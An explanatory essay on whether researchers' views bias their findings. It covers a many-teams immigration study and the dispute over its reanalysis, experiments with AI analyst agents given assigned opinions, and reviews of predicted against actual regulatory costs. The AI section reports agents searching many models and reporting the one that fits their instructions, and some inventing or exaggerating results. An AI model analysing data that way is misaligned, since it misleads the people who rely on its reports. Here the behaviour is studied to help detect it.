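Before the analysis began, the organisers asked each researcher how immigration laws in their country should change, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (more relaxed). Nearly half chose 5 or 6, 7.7% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0.

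The data came from an international survey that asks people whether the government should be responsible for providing things like health care, housing, pensions and unemployment benefits. Each team first reproduced an earlier study of 17 European countries, which had found that immigration had no effect on these attitudes. It then extended the analysis as it thought best, using surveys from 1985 to 2016 and updated immigration figures.

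The 158 researchers, working in 71 teams, produced 1,253 estimates. Each estimate is the change in support for government programmes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point, say from 10% to 11%. An estimate of −0.02 means that support falls by two percentage points. No two teams reported the same set of numbers. According to Breznau and Borjas in the City Journal article *Yes, Science Has a Political Bias Problem*, more than half of the models showed no clear effect, a quarter suggested that immigration lowers support, and 17% suggested that it raises support.

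A tenth of the estimates were below −0.071 and another tenth were above 0.052. If the effect were linear, −0.071 would mean that support falls by 71 points when immigrants' share rises by ten points. Voters in any country are unlikely to change their minds that much, so the most extreme estimates probably reflect the models more than public opinion.

### Why two analyses of one experiment disagree

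Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke found no sign that the researchers' own characteristics explained the differences between the estimates. They regressed each estimate on the team's view of immigration and many features of the model, such as its statistical method and the variables it included. The team's view had no significant effect when the regression included these features.

George Borjas, a Harvard economist known for research on how immigration affects American workers' wages, suspected that this test had missed something, and he and Breznau reanalysed the data. Borjas and Breznau (2026) argue in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* that ideology affects the results through the choice of specification, so a regression that holds the specification constant removes the effect it is meant to detect.

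The same thing could happen with the hospital dosing rule. Suppose advisers who dislike the rule tend to count 300 companies, and those who like it tend to count 100. Someone who compared only the advisers who counted 300 would find that the advisers' opinions of the rule made no difference to their results.

Borjas and Breznau called a team pro-immigration if more than half its members had chosen 5 or 6. Because so few researchers wanted tougher laws, they called a team anti-immigration if even one member had chosen 1 or 2. They called the rest moderate. The table shows each group's average estimate and its difference from the moderate teams' average, adjusted for team size, statistical skill, experience with the subject and academic discipline.

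| Teams | Number | Average estimate | Adjusted difference from moderate teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −0.019 | −0.057 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | 0 |
| Pro-immigration | 31 | +0.014 | +0.027 |

The unadjusted averages differ in the direction Borjas and Breznau expected, but the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams is only 0.033. The teams differ more in their extreme results. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, and 3.7% were positive and significant. For pro-immigration teams, the shares were 2.8% and 5.9%.

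After adjustment, the gap grows to 0.085, about two-thirds of the distance between the lowest and highest tenths of all the estimates. Its standard error is 0.031, so the true gap could plausibly be from about 0.02 to 0.15. Almost all the growth comes from adjusting for academic discipline.

Even on these figures, politics explains little of the disagreement between teams. The regression behind the 0.085 gap accounts for about 7% of the variation in the estimates, including whatever discipline, skill and team size contribute. Similarly, in Jelveh and colleagues' study of published estimates, economists' politics accounted for at most about 4%. The 2022 article's finding that researchers' characteristics leave most of the variation unexplained therefore holds, but it does not prove that those characteristics have no effect.

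To find out how ideology might enter, Borjas and Breznau looked at five choices that each team had to make:

- whether to combine the survey questions on jobs, health and other programmes into one score
- whether to measure immigration as a stock (the share of the population born abroad) or as a flow (net migration each year)
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
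- whether to include every country in the survey
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

The teams had used 58 combinations of these five choices. Borjas and Breznau replaced each model's estimate with the average estimate of all the models that used the same combination. The gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was then 0.058, or 68% of the original 0.085. They concluded that the five choices account for about two-thirds of the gap, though a different measure of the teams' views lowers the share to 54%.

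The calculation probably overstates how much the five choices explain. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations of choices with the lowest average results, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. Each of these averages comes from one side's results alone, so it will reproduce part of the gap between the two sides whatever caused it. The calculation would be more convincing if teams of both kinds had used the extreme combinations and got similar results.

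The organisers had also asked participants to grade one another's research designs without knowing who had proposed them or what results they gave. Moderate teams scored highest on average (0.35), followed by anti-immigration teams (0.03) and pro-immigration teams (−0.33). This could mean that strong views lead to worse research. Borjas and Breznau also accept that graders may have rewarded conventional designs, and that an unconventional design may be nearer the truth.

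### The four missing teams

The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reran the analysis and reproduced its numbers but rejected its conclusion. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026), they attribute the gap to three modelling decisions, the most important being how Borjas and Breznau coded academic discipline.

Borjas and Breznau categorized teams by discipline, with separate categories for some mixtures, and their regression compared teams within the same category. A team alone in its category had no comparison, so it could not help show whether views on immigration matter. This effectively excluded four teams, with 80 estimates between them, whose results went against the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding so that these teams counted, the gap between teams with different views on immigration was no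 longer statistically significant.

The other two decisions concern how Borjas and Breznau constructed the outcome and how they weighted each estimate. Both depart from the 2022 article, although Breznau co-wrote that article too. Auspurg and Brüderl found that returning to that article's methods also made the effect indistinguishable from zero.

They also object that the gap appears only after the adjustment for discipline, according to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that quotes their comment. Statisticians call this pattern suppression, because the added variable seems to have been hiding the link. The link can be real. If sociologists tended to report lower estimates than political scientists and also to be more favourable to immigration, the difference between disciplines could hide an effect of researchers' views. But Auspurg and Brüderl write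 that suppression is rare, and that it often means the model is wrong unless a theory predicts it.

Borjas and Breznau adjusted for discipline because training can shape both a researcher's politics and their methods, but they did not show why this adjustment more than doubles the estimated effect.

Auspurg and Brüderl then estimated 84 specifications, varying the adjustments, the coding of disciplines and the weights. Some models treated each team, rather than each estimate, as one observation. The effect of ideology was not significant in 81 of the 84 specifications. The three exceptions were the specification that Borjas and Breznau preferred and two close variants from their own robustness checks.

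Borjas and Breznau had reported almost the opposite. They found a significant effect in 88% of the 883 specifications they ran, using a lenient threshold that allows a 10% chance of a false alarm. Both counts can be correct because they cover different specifications. Borjas and Breznau combined the alternatives they had already tried in their own tables, while Auspurg and Brüderl varied the decisions they thought had produced the result. As Durlauf and colleagues noted in the death penalty debate, a count of specifications has no statistical meaning unless each one has a probability.

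### The authors' reply

In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reject the criticism and make three points in their defence.

Their first point is that they had already acknowledged the article's limits, in particular its small sample and its reliance on secondary data from an experiment designed for another purpose. They did warn that only nine teams counted as anti-immigration, that researchers' views were not randomly assigned, and that some participants might have hidden unpopular opinions from the organisers. They also described their evidence as exploratory. However, a general warning about small samples does not address the specific objection that the result disappears when four more teams count.

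Next, they call the claim of a coding error "simply false". They may be right that "error" is the wrong word. This kind of regression ordinarily drops a team that is alone in its category, and a researcher could choose fine categories deliberately. They had also tried two other ways of coding discipline in their original article and found similar results. But the objection does not depend on whether the coding was a mistake, because readers should doubt a result that appears only with one particular set of categories, even if those categories are defensible.

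They also maintain that Auspurg and Brüderl present no new evidence that would justify correcting their conclusions. That is hard to accept, because their own article, like the comment, used no new data and contributed only a different analysis of old data.

In a preprint of the reply dated 23 June 2026, Breznau and Borjas also write that their critics, Auspurg and Brüderl, have published checks of more than ten studies and found none of them robust. They consider this so improbable that the checks may themselves be biased. Critics can be biased, but people tend to check studies that already look doubtful, so an unbroken run of failures is less surprising than it seems. These failures also have no bearing on whether these four teams belong in the analysis, which readers can check for themselves.

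Both sides can reproduce the same numbers from the same data, but they disagree about which specification is right. Auspurg and Brüderl have the stronger case on the 0.085 gap, because that figure depends on an adjustment that more than doubles the raw gap and on categories that leave out contrary teams. They have not shown that ideology had no effect, although the blog post's title might suggest that they have. With only nine anti-immigration teams, the experiment could easily miss a modest effect, and the raw averages differ slightly in the predicted direction.

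Even if Borjas and Breznau were right about the gap, the study would not show that moral commitments affect results. The organisers asked about a policy preference, whether immigration laws should be tougher. A commenter on the blog post pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state, while many academics on the left hope for the opposite. People in both groups might choose 6 on the scale but be pleased by opposite results. If the sample included both groups, their biases could partly cancel out, and the organisers could not tell them apart.

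### AI agents as analysts

Borjas and Breznau could not see which models the teams had tried and discarded. They suggest that a busy researcher may stop when a result makes a good story, but they had no records to test this. AI agents, programs that use large language models to write and run code, can log every step. Researchers can also change an agent's instructions while keeping everything else the same, which they cannot do with a human analyst's convictions.

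Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents a version of the immigration survey. They told 20 agents in a short paragraph that they were scientists who wanted much tougher immigration laws, and told another 20 that they were scientists who wanted much looser ones. The researchers gave all the agents the same data, the same question and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously, and did not tell them to produce a particular result.

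Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, with all its earlier results available, and then had to pick one of the 100 models as its main finding. Miao and colleagues ran the same procedure on three other questions: whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two kinds of gut bacteria affects body weight. For the last two questions, they compared agents told to believe in an effect with agents told to be sceptical.

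The agents told to favour immigration tended to report that it raises support for welfare, and those told to oppose it tended to report that it lowers support. The average gap was 0.020. Reports on the other three questions also differed in the direction of the instructions. The pattern remained when Miao and colleagues used agents from another company, and when they fixed in advance the measure of immigration and the measure of support that every agent had to use.

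Each paragraph of the instructions described a political view, told the agent what the evidence on immigration and welfare generally shows, and encouraged it to trust its own judgment about which findings were credible. The prompt for every round began by telling the agent to recall its perspective. The experiment therefore combines a policy preference with a prior belief about the answer, and it repeats both ten times. A human adviser may have such a preference without the prior belief.

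### How the agents' results drifted apart

In the first round, the two groups of agents obtained nearly identical results. The gap widened over the next nine rounds as they chose different models to try. It widened again at the end, because the model an agent picked as its main finding was usually closer to its assigned view than the average model from its last round. Both the choice of models to try and the choice of main finding contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

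In the logs, two agents with opposite instructions ran a simple regression and got essentially the same small negative estimate. The agent told to oppose immigration recorded it as a consistent sign that immigration reduces support for welfare. The agent told to favour immigration attributed it to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. A careful economist might also do this, but it is worrying that the agent questioned the method only after seeing a result that did not fit its instructions.

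Adjusting for fixed differences between countries did not necessarily help. Miao and colleagues found that it made negative conclusions more likely in the 4,392 models they examined. The choice between a stock and a flow of immigrants mattered much more. Models that used the stock tended to give negative results, and those that used the flow tended to give positive ones. Agents told to favour immigration had about twice the odds of using the flow. The choice between stock and flow is also on Borjas and Breznau's list of five.

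Miao and colleagues also ran the experiment on scrambled data. They shuffled the immigration figures among roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, so that immigration levels were no longer systematically related to people's answers. The agents still disagreed, with a gap of 0.008. Since there was no real relationship to find, the gap must have come from how the agents searched and what they chose to report.

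The gap on the scrambled data is two-fifths as large as the gap on the real data. Much of the original disagreement therefore seems to have depended on patterns in the real survey that one agent could emphasise and another could adjust away. Leamer's problem is similar, because even a larger survey would not show which adjustments are right.

### What the reviewers could see

Most of the agents' reports looked sound. An AI reviewer built on a different company's model passed 137 of the 160, or 86%. Miao and colleagues also asked people with doctoral-level training in statistics to judge 40 of the reports, with three reviewers for each. In 31 cases, or 78%, at least two of the three passed the report. The pass rate did not differ significantly between agents with opposite instructions.

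These figures show that analyses with opposite conclusions can both be judged defensible, but the test was lenient. Before the review, another AI agent had checked each analysis and corrected its statistical inference where necessary. Reviewers had to pass any analysis that a competent researcher could defend as one reasonable approach, even if they would have chosen another themselves. They also often disagreed with one another, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

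Reviewers received a summary of one model but did not see the other 99, so they could not tell when an agent had tried many alternatives and kept one that suited its instructions. A minister who receives a single estimate from an adviser, or a referee who reads a single journal article, is in much the same position.

### A doubtful comparison with people

Miao and colleagues report that the agents reproduced 72% of the "human ideological gap", a much less secure result than their others. They compare the agents' gap of 0.020 with a gap of 0.028 between human teams. They calculated the human gap from the 71-team experiment that Auspurg and Brüderl and the original authors are still arguing about. Matching most of the human gap proves little if that gap comes from a few modelling decisions.

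The two gaps also measure different things. The article describes the human researchers as politically for or against immigration, but according to its methods section, Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by how strongly they believed that immigration reduces support for welfare. Teams that believed this counted as anti-immigration, and teams that doubted it counted as pro-immigration. Because this is a prior belief about facts, the method would label a researcher who wants open borders as anti-immigration if they expected immigration to erode support for welfare.

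This also explains why the two articles describe such different groups. Borjas and Breznau found only nine anti-immigration teams, but teams with that label supplied more than half of the human estimates in Miao and colleagues' comparison. Borjas and Breznau adjusted for belief in the hypothesis as a separate factor and reported that their result did not change.

None of this weakens the comparison between the two groups of agents, because Miao and colleagues assigned the instructions, so any differences come from the instructions and chance. The comparison shows that a stated view can alter an analysis when the data, the question and the analyst are otherwise the same, but not that people's views alter their analyses to the same degree.

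### Expecting a result and looking for one

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found weaker effects from expectations alone. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI help makes programmers slower, and whether watching television news brings people's policy opinions into line with their ideology. On the red-card question, 20 of 29 human teams had earlier found significant evidence of bias.

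The agents received five kinds of instruction. A second AI system then read the full record of each analysis and excluded analyses with serious faults, such as invented results or an answer to the wrong question.

| Instruction to the agent | Analyses excluded |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis is implausible | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| The hypothesis is plausible | 22% |
| Look for supporting results within normal practice | 53% |
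| Search aggressively for supporting results | 57% |

Telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible rather than implausible changed their conclusions only modestly. Instructions to look for support had a much larger effect. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most aggressive instruction than under the sceptical one, depending on the question. Excluding faulty analyses narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

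Both experiments gave agents an opinion without asking them to cheat, but only Miao and colleagues found a strong effect. Their design probably explains much of the difference. They made every agent fit 100 models, reminded it of its view before each round, and then had it choose one model. Bertran and colleagues let agents decide how much to explore and fixed in advance the quantity each had to estimate. Fixing the quantity doesn't fully explain the difference, because Miao and colleagues still found a gap when they did the same. An opinion may bias the result only a little when an analyst runs a few models, but much more when the analyst can choose which of a hundred to report.

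The excluded analyses also show why it helps reviewers to see the whole record. Agents told to look for support often searched through specifications or exaggerated their findings, and the auditing system caught many of them because it could read each step. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, the reviewers saw only a summary of the finished model, so they could not have spotted such a search. The auditing system and these reviewers judged different work by different standards, so their pass rates are not directly comparable.

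The auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models that had produced the analyses. It excluded 18% of that model's analyses, compared with 26% to 48% for the other models. Sonnet 4.5 may have done better work, or the auditor may have been biased towards work from its own model. Miao and colleagues avoided this problem by using different companies' models for analysis and review.

Another experiment suggests that the wording of a conclusion can be easier to influence than the estimate behind it. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) gave AI agents a version of the immigration experiment, and its subtitle calls them "Methodologically Diverse, Empirically Consistent, Interpretively Vulnerable". The prompt told the agents that an earlier study had found no general effect, which may have drawn their estimates together. The human teams had similar information, because they all began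 by reproducing a study that found no effect.

### Delegating the analysis

An adviser would seldom tell an AI agent to adopt an ideology, but might reveal a preference while describing the job. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) uses such requests. In one, a user preparing a brief for a policy discussion mentions that the team works with groups that "push for more open immigration". Another version mentions groups that want less immigration, and a third calls the team nonpartisan. The request also names the statistical method, so the user has made one of the main choices before the agent starts.

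If Bertran and colleagues are right, a passing remark like this will usually shift the result only a little. The larger risk comes from follow-up questions. An adviser who opposes the dosing rule might ask for an estimate of deaths caused by faulty software, find it surprisingly high, and ask the agent to check whether it has counted patients who were already dying. That question is reasonable, but if the adviser would not have asked it about a low estimate, they are steering the analysis, perhaps without noticing.

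People have always been able to run many analyses and report the one they prefer, but it used to take more work. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, an agent took about 15 minutes and $1.68 to fit 100 models and report one. An adviser could run 20 agents for about $34 and pass on whichever report looked best. Borjas and Breznau expect AI to make such searches much cheaper for researchers with an ideological motive. The adviser need not be dishonest, because someone who believes a rule will save lives can easily believe that the analysis that supports it is the most careful one.

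Agents can also make results look more certain. On the immigration question, Miao and colleagues compared the ratio of each estimate to its standard error, which is the usual basis for calling a result significant. The average ratio differed by 5.7 between the two groups of agents and by 0.6 between the human groups. A reader who sees two highly significant results with opposite signs has little reason to trust either, but an adviser's report normally includes only one.

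The choice of AI system can also change the answer. Bertran and colleagues found that different models, given the same instruction, often produced different conclusions about whether the evidence on referees and on programmers supported the hypothesis. An adviser might try two systems and keep the one whose answer they prefer, without thinking of this as a choice of method.

Delegating analysis to AI agents has the advantage of leaving a complete record, which human analysis usually lacks. Fisher never had to show which estimates of the gain from Prohibition he had considered and dropped. A client can ask an adviser who uses AI agents for the prompts and logs. Miao and colleagues use such logs to calculate how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. The records are useful only if the adviser hands over all of them, including those from sessions that ended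 in an unwelcome answer.

Advisers on AI regulation face an extra difficulty, because the rule may cover the company that built their analytical tool. Borjas and Breznau warn that an AI system's output may reflect its creators' bias, but neither of the experiments that assigned opinions to agents tested whether the agents' results favour the company that made them. An adviser could check by giving the same data and instructions to systems from several companies, though this could miss a bias the systems share, since all the companies might prefer a weaker rule.

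## Checking predicted costs of regulation against actual costs

If all the analysts, human or artificial, share a bias, comparing them with each other will not expose it, but comparing a forecast with what later happened can, because the outcome does not depend on what they hoped for. *Retrospective evaluation of chemical regulations*, published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, treats assessments made before a rule takes effect as hypotheses. If an adviser forecast that the hospital dosing rule would cost companies $60 million a year and they later spent $20 million a year, the forecast was wrong, no matter how many reviewers had approved it.

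Few forecasts of a regulation's costs are ever checked against the actual costs. Published American rules rarely include numerical estimates of costs or benefits, according to the Mercatus Center's *Three Myths about Federal Regulation*, so many have no forecast to check. Agencies also have little reason to look back. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, observes that the best their analysts can hope for is to learn that they did their job competently. Every president since Jimmy Carter has urged agencies to reassess old rules, but these exercises rarely involve a fresh cost-benefit analysis, as Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) note in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*. Missing information is another obstacle, according to *Lack of Information Hinders Regulatory Review*, a report for which the American Action Forum, a centre-right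 think tank, selected 14 American rules to check.

Like a forecast, a retrospective study of a regulation's costs has to estimate what would have happened without the regulation. The analyst has more data than the original forecaster had, but still makes judgments that moral commitments could affect.

### Twenty-five forecasts

The best-known set of comparisons between predicted and actual costs is *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, a 1999 draft by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, three economists at Resources for the Future. It covers 25 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. For each rule, a government agency had forecast the cost and someone, usually an independent researcher, had later estimated the actual cost. The economists counted a forecast as accurate if the later estimate was within 25% of it or inside the agency's own margin of error.

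| What the agency forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or other harm | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

According to the draft's abstract, six forecasts were too low, but that is the count for cost per unit, and the count for total cost is two. In the published article, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) examined 28 rules and found that forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 and too low for three.

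The first row of the table explains much of the last, because a rule that achieves less than planned usually costs less too. When a random share of companies ignored the dosing rule, costs and the number of deaths prevented fell together, and a look-back would show only that the cost forecast was too high. This happened with a 1970s rule on coke oven fumes issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces. The industry spent far less than OSHA had forecast, mainly because many plants did not fully comply, but each unit of reduction cost more than the agency had expected.

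Wrong baselines have the same effect. OSHA overestimated how much asbestos workers were breathing before its 1972 rule, so there was less to clean up than it had expected. When EPA forecast the cost of the 1990 acid rain programme, which made power stations cut sulphur dioxide, it did not foresee about two million tons of reductions that would have happened anyway. These were mainly due to railway deregulation, which had made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport.

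The third explanation, unforeseen innovation, is the only one that makes a rule's benefits greater, relative to its costs, than forecast. Before the government limited a chemical residue in cattle, officials estimated that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers found ways to reduce the residue and had to destroy only three. Power stations found that they could mix 40% low-sulphur coal into their fuel, when engineers had expected 5%. But the new smelting technologies OSHA was counting on for its 1978 lead rule never became widespread.

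### Later reviews

*Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern 2018) reports 34 comparisons of forecasts with actual outcomes, drawn from nine new studies. Of the 12 cost forecasts, ten were too high and two too low. Of the 22 forecasts of benefits or effectiveness, ten were too high, six too low and six accurate. Morgenstern calls this a slight tendency to overestimate both, and warns that the cases are too few and too varied for statistical conclusions.

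The warning matters most for costs, because nine of the ten overestimates come from two of the studies. One covers a loan programme for sewage works in four states and relies partly on how much money the plants asked for, which Morgenstern accepts may be an imperfect measure of cost.

The other study covers energy standards for five household appliances. The Department of Energy overestimated the appliances' prices and underestimated their energy savings. *Cost-effectiveness of climate regulations depends on non-climate benefits* (2025) reports little evidence that lower-than-expected costs ever come with higher-than-expected benefits, and these standards look like five counterexamples. They are imperfect ones, because the study credited the standards with all the technical progress that the department had failed to predict, and because American owners of front-loading washing machines later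 won compensation for mould.

Fraas and colleagues reviewed 28 published studies of 13 EPA rules and found that cost forecasts were not consistently too high or too low. They could judge the forecast of total cost for only three rules. It was probably too high for two and about right for the early years of the third, the acid rain programme. The forecast of cost per unit was probably too high for four rules and too low for two, at least for some firms.

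For ten of the 13 rules, firms complied in ways that EPA had not forecast. For example, EPA expected most car plants to control fumes from painting with expensive equipment, but carmakers asked their suppliers for different paint. Using a wrong baseline contributed to errors in EPA's cost estimates for eight rules, and misjudging new technology contributed for six.

EPA's worst error on costs made the rule look cheaper than it was. Its 2010 standard required fuel companies to use set amounts of renewable fuel, including ethanol made from grasses and farm waste, an industry that barely developed. Companies could meet their obligations by buying credits, and in 2013 and 2014 credit prices rose to as much as 1,400% above EPA's cost estimate, though speculation probably explains part of the rise. EPA had also relied on a single forecast that petrol would cost nearly twice as much per gallon as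 ethanol by 2022, but the two prices moved closely together.

Reviewers can also disagree about the same rule. Harrington and colleagues judged EPA's cost forecast for the second phase of the acid rain programme too high, relying on models because the phase had not yet begun. Morgenstern judged it too low, and Fraas and colleagues judged the cost per unit too high, although both relied on the same later study. Morgenstern compared what the power companies spent with the cheapest solution a model could find. A reader who saw only one of these verdicts would not know how much depended on the choice of comparison.

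### Too high is not always biased

Simpson shows that most forecasts can be too high even if forecasters don't overestimate costs on average. Suppose that a kind of rule costs $70 million four times out of five and $220 million the fifth time, when something goes badly wrong, for an average of $100 million. An agency that always forecasts $100 million is right on average, but its forecast is too high in 80% of cases. Actual costs probably do follow a lopsided pattern like this, because they can exceed a forecast by much more than they can fall below it.

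Averaging the ratio of predicted to actual cost is also misleading. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, a forecast of $100 million is unbiased. But the ratio will be 2 half the time and 0.67 the other half, so it averages 1.33, which looks like a 33% overestimate.

Simpson instead fitted a line to the data:

actual cost = a + b × predicted cost

If forecasts are unbiased, a should be 0 and b should be 1. Simpson estimated a at −0.09 and b at 0.95, with standard errors of 0.13 and 0.08, so the data are consistent with no bias. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since only 18 rules had usable figures and only one was EPA's. Individual errors were also large, with one forecast about a fifth of the actual cost and another 11 times too high. If the dosing rule's $60 million forecast were off by either factor, the true cost would be about $290 million or about $5 million.

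Simpson therefore thinks it is premature to lower every cost forecast on the assumption that regulators exaggerate. The evidence gives an adviser a better reason to widen the range of estimated costs than to shift it.

### Regulators, industry and outsiders

Comparing different people's forecasts for the same rule comes closest to testing whether the forecaster's position matters. Simpson summarises several such comparisons. The consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett (1980) compared forecasts of capital spending under five rules from the 1970s, and found that industry's were too high for four and EPA's too high for three. Anderson and Sherwood (2002) examined 17 rules on fuels and vehicles, and found that EPA's forecasts of price rises were generally closer to the outcome than industry's.

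Hart Hodges (1997) found that cost forecasts were too high for all 12 of the rules he examined, and more than double the actual cost for 11. Hodges concentrated on industry's forecasts, so his result is weak evidence about regulators' forecasts. People often confuse the two kinds of forecast. Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide ran as high as $1,500 a ton, and permits to emit a ton later sold for about $150. Harrington and colleagues point out that campaigners have used this gap as evidence that the government overestimates costs.

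Independent analysts were not clearly more accurate in these records. In 1986 the research organisation RAND overestimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. EPA's estimate two years later was mostly too low, though its pessimistic version was about right for the first cuts. The comparison favours neither, because EPA had two more years of research into substitutes to draw on, and governments then agreed to a faster phase-out than EPA had assumed.

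### Whether commitments caused the errors

Harrington and colleagues found that EPA and OSHA forecasts of cost per unit were too high about as often as too low, and that forecasts of total cost were usually too high. An official determined to get a rule adopted would want forecasts that were too low, so these results don't support the argument by some critics of regulation that agencies understate costs because they exist to regulate.

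The overestimates of benefits fit the critics' suspicion better, but many came with overestimates of cost. These paired errors seldom change the advice, because overstating costs and benefits in the same proportion cannot turn a net loss into a net gain.

Harrington and colleagues offer reasons for high cost forecasts that are unrelated to moral commitments. Agencies often have to show a court that firms can meet a rule with existing technology, so they price that technology even though firms may find something cheaper. They get much of their data from the industry, where an analyst who is asked for a quick figure may quote the price of standard equipment. Firms also protest when a forecast is too low, but nobody has much reason to protest when it is too high.

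By contrast, governments are notorious for underestimating the cost of public works they pay for themselves. In eight American cities, local officials grossly overestimated how many people would use new railways and underestimated what the railways would cost. Officials and contractors both gain from a low estimate for such projects. Officials seem unlikely to care more about railways than about clean air, so the direction of the error probably depends more on who will complain than on what officials believe. A government might therefore overestimate the cost of an AI rule that developers oppose and underestimate the cost of a testing laboratory that it runs itself.

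Industry's higher cost forecasts are consistent with its financial interest, though firms may also not know yet how cheaply they can comply. Financial interests don't always favor high forecasts, either. The chemical company DuPont held patents on substitutes for CFCs and may have seen the phase-out as a chance to gain customers.

These reviews don't rule out an effect of moral commitments, because they didn't measure them. Fraas and colleagues say they cannot use their data to test ideas about the motives of EPA's decision makers and analysts. A proper test would record forecasters' beliefs about a rule beforehand, have them forecast its cost separately, and compare the forecasts with the actual cost.

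Commitments are easier to see in the cases people cite. People who think governments underestimate costs tend to cite whole programmes that grew, such as Superfund, the American scheme for cleaning up toxic waste. Those who think governments overestimate costs cite single rules, such as the one on sulphur dioxide. Deregulation also tests whether each side is consistent, because its savings are forecasts too. Federal agencies finalised $129.7 billion in net regulatory savings in 2025, most of it from two actions, according to the American Action Forum's *2025* (2026). If agencies tend to exaggerate what rules cost, they probably also exaggerate what repeal saves, so an adviser who marks down one figure should mark down the other.

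### Which rules get checked

Researchers study the rules they can find data on. Power stations report their fuel and emissions in detail, so about half of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed are about power stations. Morgenstern and colleagues first planned to examine entire classes of rules, which would have limited their freedom to choose which rules to study, but the data were not good enough.

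Economists' own preferences may also influence which rules they study. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 draft used tradable permits, charges or similar incentives, although such rules were a tiny fraction of all regulation. Cost forecasts were too high for seven of those eight. Harrington and colleagues compared economists' interest in such schemes to parents' interest in a child's performance at school. They suspected that their sample might exaggerate the general tendency to overestimate costs.

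The reviewers have interests too. Simpson worked at EPA when he questioned whether regulators are biased. Two of the three economists who wrote the 2021 review also worked there, and EPA partly paid for the 1999 draft. Their lists of cases and reasoning are public, so a sceptic can check them.

Predicted costs can be checked against actual costs only for rules that were adopted. If governments tend to drop rules that look expensive, some of the dropped rules would have been cheap despite their high forecasts, and the comparison leaves them out.

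### Lessons for a fast-changing technology

These reviews cover rules on matters such as fuels, factory fumes and appliances, but none on software or privacy. The finding that transfers best to AI comes from Morgenstern, who reports that agencies relied on old information about what firms were already doing, and so overestimated both costs and benefits. AI developers can change how they test their models within months, so a survey of their practices would go out of date before most rules took effect.

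The lesson about innovation is less clear. If a rule sets a goal and lets developers choose how to meet it, a cost forecast based on today's methods may well prove too high. If the rule requires a kind of test that nobody yet knows how to perform, the renewable fuel standard is the closer precedent.

The reviews also provide almost no evidence on one of the main objections to regulating AI, that it will prevent useful inventions. They compare direct spending on compliance and leave out diverted management time and abandoned research, which are hard to attribute to a single rule. Harrington and colleagues cite models of the whole American economy in which the long-run cost of environmental regulation exceeds direct spending by 30% to 50%, but add that such models may be untestable. Advisers therefore cannot use these reviews to support or dismiss a forecast of lost innovation.

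Most cost predictions for AI rules cannot yet be checked against actual costs, and comparing them with other forecasts is no substitute. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* asked three chatbots to estimate the cost of complying with California privacy provisions and a federal reporting rule. Their estimates were much higher than the official ones, which the post took as a sign that officials systematically underestimate costs. The chatbots' estimates may be right, but confirming them would require data on what companies actually spent.

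That spending will be harder to measure for frontier AI than it was for paper mills. Researchers could compare regulated mills with similar mills that a rule did not cover, but only a few companies build the most capable models, and a rule might cover all of them. Unless governments start collecting records of costs and testing practices before a rule takes effect, researchers will have little to compare.

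## Estimates of what complying with AI regulation costs

Even without records of what firms spend on complying with AI rules, readers can check whether a cost forecast follows from its inputs. Forecasters usually multiply coverage by the cost of full compliance and by the share of the work that firms would not have done anyway. Two disputes, over the EU's AI Act and California's privacy rules, were mostly about coverage and how much firms would have done anyway. In both, the opposing sides published enough for a reader to redo the calculations.

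### The €31 billion estimate for Europe

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act. The Act would ban a few uses of AI and put its main requirements on "high-risk" systems, those that could threaten someone's safety or livelihood. Companies selling such systems would have to train them on unbiased data, provide for human oversight and run a quality management system, which means documented procedures for checking their own work.

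Benjamin Mueller calculated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. Mueller was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that the news site Tech Monitor calls pro-industry. He told Tech Monitor that he did not oppose all regulation, but saw "no urgent need to rush to regulate" because existing laws already covered discrimination and labour rights.

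Mueller took his cost rate from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies carried out for the Commission. The study estimated that compliance would add 17% to the cost of an AI system if the firm met none of the requirements already. €31 billion is 17% of about €182 billion, so Mueller must have applied the rate to roughly that much investment.

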